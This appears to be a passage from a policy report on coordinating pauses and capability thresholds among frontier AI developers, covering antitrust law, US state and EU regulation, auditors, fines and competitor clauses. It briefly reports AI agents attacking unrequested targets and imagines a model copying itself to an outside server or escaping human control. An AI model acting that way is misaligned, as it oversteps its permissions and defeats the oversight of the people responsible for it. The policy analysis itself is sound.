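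B will probably want to restart before A does. If they share an auditor, B needs the auditor's permission, but the scheme doesn't specify whether B must wait for A's model to be fixed or only show that its own is safe.

### What the scheme leaves open

Alaga and Schuett don't propose danger thresholds or define "similar". They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. If "similar" meant at least 80 percent of the compute that A used, a rival at 79 percent could continue, and announcing the cutoff would reveal something about A's model. A shared auditor could avoid that disclosure by comparing the models itself and telling each company only whether it must stop.

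False alarms would also do much more harm than they do under a single company's policy. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 38 percent, and each one could stop several companies. To bring that down to about 5 percent, the error rate per test would have to fall to 0.2 percent. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for this reason, but a higher threshold misses more of the dangerous models.

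They argue that the scheme gives developers a reason to share safety research, since any rival's failure could stop them too. But for the same reason, developers would prefer easy tests. If each developer pauses only when its own model fails, developer B gains when developer A's model is found to be dangerous. Under a joint pause B would have to stop too, so it has less reason to scrutinize A's testing, though it would still want to catch A training in secret during a pause.

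Companies could also misuse the trigger. A leader might fake a failure in order to hold back its competitors, and a company that was behind might fake one to gain time. If developers kept improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump afterwards. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, the first run after a six-month pause would get about 1.7 times as much out of the same computers.

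### Who can compel a pause

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who can compel a pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody; there is only public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer that failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
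| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

A failed test triggers the pause in the last three versions. In the voluntary version, developers may respond to a failure however they like.

A contract can make a breach expensive, but courts often can't force a company to do what it promised, so a developer may pay the penalty if it is smaller than the revenue it would lose by pausing. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. They also suggest that cloud providers could require pauses in their terms of service and cut off a company that keeps training. That might work against a startup that rents its computers, but not against Google, which owns its data centres.

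They consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept, and think that governments should eventually require pausing by law. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for individual pausing, but the question didn't cover whether a company should stop because of a rival's result.

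### Filing the response beforehand

Mengesha's registry, introduced earlier as a remedy for cheap talk, would also address a weakness of published thresholds. Rivals can learn from a threshold when a company will act, but often not what it will do, how it will decide, or whether anyone else is ready to help.

A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. In one scenario, a model might copy itself to an outside server but be unable to improve itself, a case that falls between the categories in current frameworks. Developers and the other participants would each file a plan that lists the trigger for their response, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

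For example, a developer's plan might rely on a cloud provider to shut down the server within an hour, while the provider's plan requires a day's notice. The two companies could fix this before an emergency. Publishing the developer's threshold would not reveal the conflict, which is over how quickly the provider can shut down the server.

The registry could also reveal when companies have each made their promise to pause conditional on the others pausing. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. If every company filed that plan, they could all follow it without any of them ever slowing down. A reviewer comparing the plans could point out that the companies need a common signal for when to start, such as a test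 result.

Companies that file good plans would receive benefits such as lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha acknowledges that some might still file plans they don't intend to follow, and that companies or officials could influence which scenarios the panel chooses. The registry also sets no common threshold, so it would work better as an addition to a pausing agreement than as a substitute for one.

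### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. It does this well, since each company can now see that senior people at its rivals share the worry. But because the statement names no threshold, companies can't learn from it where their rivals would stop.

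In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. A pause triggered by a failed test avoids this problem because it begins only when there is a dangerous model to study.

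His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (the next section covers how this works).
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the steps includes a measurable threshold. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example of what the second step could mean: a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment checks before further development or release. This example has the form of a usable threshold, but the firm doesn't say what the rate or the checks would be.

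For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside the companies could see much more than a satellite, but only in countries that let them in.

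### Part 2 and its waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published *Part 2*, which moves from voluntary coordination to law. It proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two would slow companies down.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which starts when training ends.

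How much this would slow a company depends on how often it produces new models. Suppose each model finishes training 134 days after the last, the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A new model could then help build its successor for 120 days after a 14-day wait, 74 days after a 60-day wait, or 44 days after a 90-day wait. If new models came every 80 days, a 90-day wait would prevent each model from helping with its immediate successor at all. The rule would therefore restrict developers more as progress sped up, as a speed limit should. However, older models could keep helping throughout the wait, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model.

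For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them.

| Proposal | What would trigger a slowdown | Figure given |
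|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | None |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Not stated | None |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Not stated; companies would agree on limits | None |
| *Part 2*, waiting period | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days, but none for "much" |
| *Part 2*, capability thresholds | A model whose safety lags behind its ability | None |

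The only number in the table is the length of a delay, and it doesn't determine when the delay begins. Two companies could agree to wait 90 days and still disagree about whether a new model requires the wait. OpenAI's perplexity proposal includes a measure but no limit. Leaving the numbers to an agency is reasonable, because a law is hard to update and tests go out of date within months. But until an agency chooses them, no developer can tell from these proposals where its rivals would have to stop.

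Some critics want a complete stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The ban would also need a measurable definition of that phrase. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer matters because the argument about authoritarian states applies to a joint agreement only if some of them stay out.

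### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the justification. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are usually in this group.

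A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, assesses the legal risk of each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because there is no agreement, while a pausing contract carries the most. The mutual auditor version is easier to defend because each company signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product. He points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

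Safety may not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an association of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost.

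OpenAI's charter shows how a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. OpenAI pledges to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger but doesn't specify who would estimate that chance.

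Article 101(1) of the European Union's founding treaty contains a similar prohibition, and Article 101(3) allows exemptions. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) identifies possible conflicts between these rules and cooperation on AI safety, and suggests ways to reduce them.

### What the safe harbours cover

Existing US protections cover research and information better than they cover delay:

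| Protection | What it offers | Does it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and damages limited to the actual loss | No; it excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | No |
| Business review by the Department of Justice | Guidance on one specific proposal | Only if the department is satisfied with the proposal |

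The government also used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for low-risk projects. It withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and by June 2026 it had opened an inquiry into possible replacements.

A shared safety standard carries less legal risk than a shared limit on how often companies release models, because it leaves them free to compete on pace. If developers agree not to release a model until their monitoring catches 300 planted attacks in a row, a company with excellent monitoring might pass within a week and release immediately. If they agree to release no more than one frontier model every six months, better safety work doesn't get anyone to market sooner. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between promising to slow down together and promising to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

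The risk is lower but not zero, because the engineers' ban on bidding was also a professional standard, and a safety standard that nobody could meet would work like a pause. Developers would be safest with a standard that an independent body wrote, that some companies could already meet, and that didn't mention release dates.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei argued in September that some useful forms of coordination would require government mediation or antitrust waivers. This is probably true of limits on the rate of progress. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment to the research act that would allow restrictions on output if they demonstrably reduce risk, are temporary and are open to review.

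One argument against an exemption is that companies can do a lot without one. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with each other, and have an auditor relay warnings. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself thinks companies can and should work on voluntary standards while they wait for legislation. A broad exemption could also give companies cover for ordinary collusion, such as delaying a cheaper product, which is why Felstead opposes a general exemption.

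A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a threshold would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The rules in *Part 2* would have this advantage over the voluntary limits that Amodei proposed in September. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but wrote in June that nothing suggested it was imminent. Until such a law is in place, developers would be wise to start with common tests and standards and leave joint limits on speed to governments.

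### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that rules from the leading companies would protect their lead. The economist George Stigler argued more generally half a century ago that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Amodei's September essay gives the objection some support, since he writes that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

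Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a set revenue. The law he outlines in *Part 2* would also apply only to frontier companies.

Gomez's objection applies much less to a limit on capability than to a limit on annual gains. Suppose the leader is at 120 on a capability scale and a follower is at 100. If nobody may gain more than 10 points a year, the follower can never catch up with a leader that moves at the limit. If nobody may go above 125 until safety improves, the leader can gain only 5 points, and the follower can catch up but not overtake. Waiting periods also tend to help followers, because they apply to much more capable models.

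Assessment costs can favour the leading companies even when the threshold itself doesn't. A $100 million safety assessment takes 0.25 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $40 billion, but 10 percent from one that earns $1 billion. A revenue exemption protects the smaller company only until its revenue passes the limit or, if the law also covers any frontier model, until it builds one. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or charging for them in proportion to revenue.

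Gomez also has a commercial interest. METR's survey found no capability thresholds in Cohere's policy, so a mandatory threshold could require more of the company. His objection may still be right, but his interest is a good reason to keep both the leading developers and their challengers from setting the threshold.

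## Auditors, standards bodies and laws

Someone has to enforce a threshold, no matter who sets it. The enforcer can hold a developer either to its own framework or to a limit that applies to every developer. Suppose company A promises to withhold any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in 10 or more of 50 runs, while company B sets its limit at 40. Each releases a model that succeeds in 20 runs. A regulator that enforces the companies' own frameworks can fine A but not B, although the two models did equally well on the test. If it enforces a common limit of 10 runs, it can fine both.

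Almost all the laws and voluntary schemes for frontier AI take the first approach:

| Instrument | Who sets the capability threshold | Who checks, and with what access | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to withdraw the model |
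| California's SB 53 | The developer | The Attorney General, who depends on company reports and whistleblowers | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A state office that receives company reports, and the Attorney General | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires, under access rules set by the law | Enforcement much like that of the other two states |
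| White House Accord | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires, with no stated access | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Outsiders with access similar to an employee's | Nothing announced |
| Planned industry standards body | Possibly the body itself | Not announced | Not announced |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), enforces each company's own framework and sets no capability, test or score at which every developer must act. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", and it can be penalized if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

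The figures that apply to everyone mostly determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

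This definition may have made frameworks slightly more alike, since OpenAI adopted its figures in the governance framework mentioned earlier. Developers in California must plan for the same defined harm, but each decides which abilities would make it likely and how to test for them.

A developer may also change its threshold, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A company could raise its threshold on 1 March, release a model that day and explain the change on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment at release, but rivals might not learn for a month that the threshold had been raised.

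SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law gives the state no power to test models or inspect companies, so if a company secretly broke its own framework, the state would probably learn of it from an employee.

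The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. If 30 such employees knew about a breach, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 60 percent. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from this protection, which could matter for outside testers.

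Rivals would learn little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The reports make a fine more likely, but they do little to help rivals notice and respond to a breach sooner.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, but they still choose the thresholds.

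New York differs more in how it supervises companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs.

The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the office can add reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to make every developer publish its result on the same test, which would give rivals a common measurement even if each company kept its own limit.

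Governor Kathy Hochul first signed a stronger version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It required an independent audit every year, with a summary for the state and a redacted copy for the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the text with one much closer to California's and dropped the audit.

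Illinois has since become the first state to require independent audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, but the audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. This is an improvement, but the auditor verifies compliance, not whether the company chose a sensible threshold. If company B promised to stop at 40 successful runs and released its model after 20, the auditor should find no breach. The audit could make company A more confident that B will stop at 40, but it gives A no reason to keep its own limit at 10.

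MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that OpenAI endorses them as the basis for a de facto national standard. The laws set a common standard for publishing and reporting, but not for thresholds, so a company can comply with all three while setting its own far above a rival's.

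California legislators have also proposed rules for auditors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Such a body could hold all its clients to one threshold, but if developers could choose among several bodies, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The final terms of both bills in 2026 are unconfirmed.

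### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator much stronger powers. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so the code has no common capability threshold either.

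The code calls for independent outside evaluators to test new models. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough, and companies that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI developer and require access to its model, including the source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

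The Commission could use these powers to set a common threshold through individual decisions. If it made company A withdraw a model that succeeded in 20 of 50 runs, company B would have good reason to expect the same treatment, whatever B had promised in its own framework. But B would have to infer the threshold from A's case, and the Commission might not publish the model's score. Under the Act's original timetable, enforcement for these models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use its powers.

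### How much the fines deter

By the penalty condition explained earlier, a fine *F* deters a breach only if *pF* is greater than the gain, where *p* is the probability that the company has to pay. For a company with a turnover of at least €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The necessary probability is therefore the gain divided by 3 percent of turnover:

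| Gain from the breach, as a share of turnover | *p* needed at the maximum fine | *p* needed at a third of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 33% | 100% |
| 2% | 67% | No probability is enough |
| 3% | 100% | No probability is enough |

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion and faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. Skipping some safety work would let it release a model six weeks early and raise its revenue by 5 percent during those weeks. The gain would be about €230 million (ignoring costs), so a 19 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. But if the new customers stayed for a full year, the gain would be €2 billion, and even the certainty of the maximum fine wouldn't deter it.

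Detection is only the first step towards a fine. If an auditor has a 70 percent chance of noticing a breach and an 80 percent chance of reporting it, and the Commission then has a 50 percent chance of imposing the maximum fine, *p* is 28 percent and the fine would deter gains of up to about €340 million.

Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover. If the company's revenue had tripled to €40 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be only €400 million, and it would have to be 58 percent likely to deter the company from seeking the gain of €230 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which could ruin a small developer.

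The threat of an order to withdraw the model could deter violations that bring much larger gains. Suppose the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and an order costs it half a year of those sales. It would lose €4 billion in sales, and the maximum fine would bring the total penalty to €5.2 billion. A 38 percent chance of incurring both would deter even a violation that brings the gain of €2 billion. However, a developer may doubt that the Commission would take a popular product away from European customers.

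The American fines are tiny by comparison. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. Neither California's nor New York's penalty clause defines how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a 30-day breach separately, the maximum would be $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. That still wouldn't deter a company from a breach that gained it $230 million, so these laws must deter mainly through bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

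### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The US government reviews frontier models before release only if their developers agree. President Donald Trump signed an order on 2 June that created a voluntary review for "covered frontier models" (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI called the policy an important step (Fortune, 2026), but their support is weak evidence that they would accept a compulsory review, because a developer that expects a bad result can opt out of a voluntary one.

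The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a common testing programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not set a test score that would keep a model off the market.

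It is unconfirmed how far this bill or any similar one had advanced by December 2026, but Amodei was still asking for a federal law on 30 November. The administration's plan, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), was only a proposal in July. A federal law could also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where a conflicting federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could replace the state laws with a common minimum standard or with something weaker than either.

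In the meantime, the main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
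2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord sets no capability thresholds. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore apply six different standards, and rival developers would have no way to compare the results.

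On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for some of these steps. CNA reports that the companies will form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they need exist. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. If the companies agree on a single minimum, it could become the first common standard for controls, though probably not for capabilities. If each writes its own, the accord will add an auditor to the companies' existing frameworks.

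The previous set of White House pledges shows how fragile such promises can be. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep the commitments they had made under President Joe Biden, and only some explicitly said yes. Companies had made progress on some of the pledges, such as security testing, but FedScoop couldn't tell whether the pledges were the reason.

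### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit may find a breach too late for rivals to respond. In the earlier example of a repeated game, cheating was unprofitable only if a rival noticed it within ten rounds. If a round is a month, a company that cheats just after its yearly audit could go undetected for twelve rounds. An evaluator who works inside the company might notice within weeks.

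Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators are supposed to have ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would let them examine unreleased models and follow decisions as the company makes them. An auditor who sees only finished reports has to rely on the company to disclose which models exist.

Neither company is confirmed to have had permanent evaluators in place by early December. The closest published example is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, described earlier. METR was able to publish a conclusion that criticised Anthropic's risk report, though with heavy redactions. It had no announced power to stop a training run or a release.

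Evaluators can make a threshold more credible without having a veto, but they need access to all frontier models in training, including any the company would prefer not to discuss. They should also be able to report a breach to a regulator without the company's permission. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, it should have to announce the end immediately, so that rivals know the evaluators are no longer checking.

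### Who pays the auditor

Illinois requires the yearly audit to be independent, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains, but the developer still hires the auditor. Even an auditor with no other ties to the company may hope for another contract next year.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report has a 50 percent chance of losing it the client, the report costs the auditor $5 million on average. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will later expose a breach the auditor did not report, the penalty for silence must exceed $50 million to outweigh that cost. Few small evaluation groups could pay that much, although the damage to their reputation would also help deter them.

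Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be simpler. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its oversight office. A state could fund audits the same way and assign each auditor for a fixed term. Developers would still pay, but no auditor would lose work by reporting a breach. The arrangement should also cover free computing credits and early access to models, because a developer could withdraw these after a bad report.

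Auditors also need the right to publish. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions publication requirements for audit results in Illinois. California and New York let developers redact their own documents to protect trade secrets and security, but require them to describe each redaction and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule could work for audits, as long as the auditor, not the company, writes the published conclusion.

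The published part of an audit could be short. Rivals mainly need to know which thresholds the auditor checked, whether the company crossed them, whether the required safeguards were in place, and what the auditor was unable to see. The evidence can go to a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends legal protection, known as safe harbours, for outside evaluators who test models. Without it, a developer could threaten to sue over an unwelcome finding.

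### A standard that the laws could enforce

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* places the first discussions before the September pacing essay. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that the three companies were working together on safety. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

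This body is the most likely of the voluntary schemes to produce a common capability threshold, but the companies have not announced a threshold or any penalty for members that ignore it. Its lack of government oversight is a serious weakness, because self-policing seems to work better when a regulator backs it, as in the nuclear industry. Smaller developers such as Cohere also have reason to worry about standards written by three of their largest competitors.

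The state laws enforce only a developer's own promises, but they could supply some of the missing enforcement if developers made the same promises. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Suppose the new body adopts a cyber floor like the one Anterola and colleagues proposed, and its members copy it into their frameworks. A member that then released a model past the floor without the promised safeguards would violate its own framework. California and New York could fine it, and from 2028 its Illinois auditor should report the breach.

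This would work only for developers that chose to adopt the floor. State regulators could do nothing under these laws to a company that stayed out and set a higher limit. A member could also leave by amending its framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the other members would soon know.

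## How competition weakens thresholds

A developer under pressure from rivals seldom needs to break its own safety framework. It can use an exception, rewrite the text, or interpret a vague phrase in its own favour. A regulator that enforces only that framework would have little to object to in any of these cases.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models in some way. Their count includes Shanghai AI Lab, which METR's doesn't.

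Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to cases where any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks, but both added one in the first half of 2025.

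| Framework | What the rival must have done | What the developer may relax | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk | The safeguards required at that threshold | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Nothing specific, but risk across the industry must be high | No named safeguard; the comparison can help justify going ahead | Readers of its public risk report; its board and trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
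| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards required for that capability | The public, with information to support the decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security | Its recommended security levels | Not stated |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions could still allow much weaker safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 harmful requests and a rival's stop 50, OpenAI could let its own fall to 51 and remain more protective than the rival. It would then answer 49 harmful requests in every 100 instead of 5. Only the condition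 about overall risk might prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no separate clause in their 2025 frameworks, but their thresholds involved a similar comparison. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's baseline of public research and tools might include rivals' models. Meta went furthest, because a model met its critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, an attacker without access to one could use the other, so neither model meets the definition, although both are dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this wording in practice.

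It is unconfirmed whether any developer has formally used one of these clauses, or whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have since changed theirs.

### When relaxing makes no difference

Anthropic defended its old clause by arguing that the company would add little to a danger that a rival had already created. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research if they stopped while others continued. A company that holds back alone may therefore give up its lead without making anyone safer.

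This argument is sound if everyone who wants to misuse the careful company's model can switch to a rival's unguarded model that is just as capable, because the careful company's safeguards then stop nobody. But if 100 people try to use the careful company's model for an attack, and 30 of them would give up or fail with the rival's, the safeguards still stop 30 attackers. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect some attackers not to switch. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it hard to run. Some could also combine two models with different strengths, so a second unguarded model would add to the danger even if the first is freely available.

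The argument is much weaker for accidents. The harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people who use unguarded models. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 percent.

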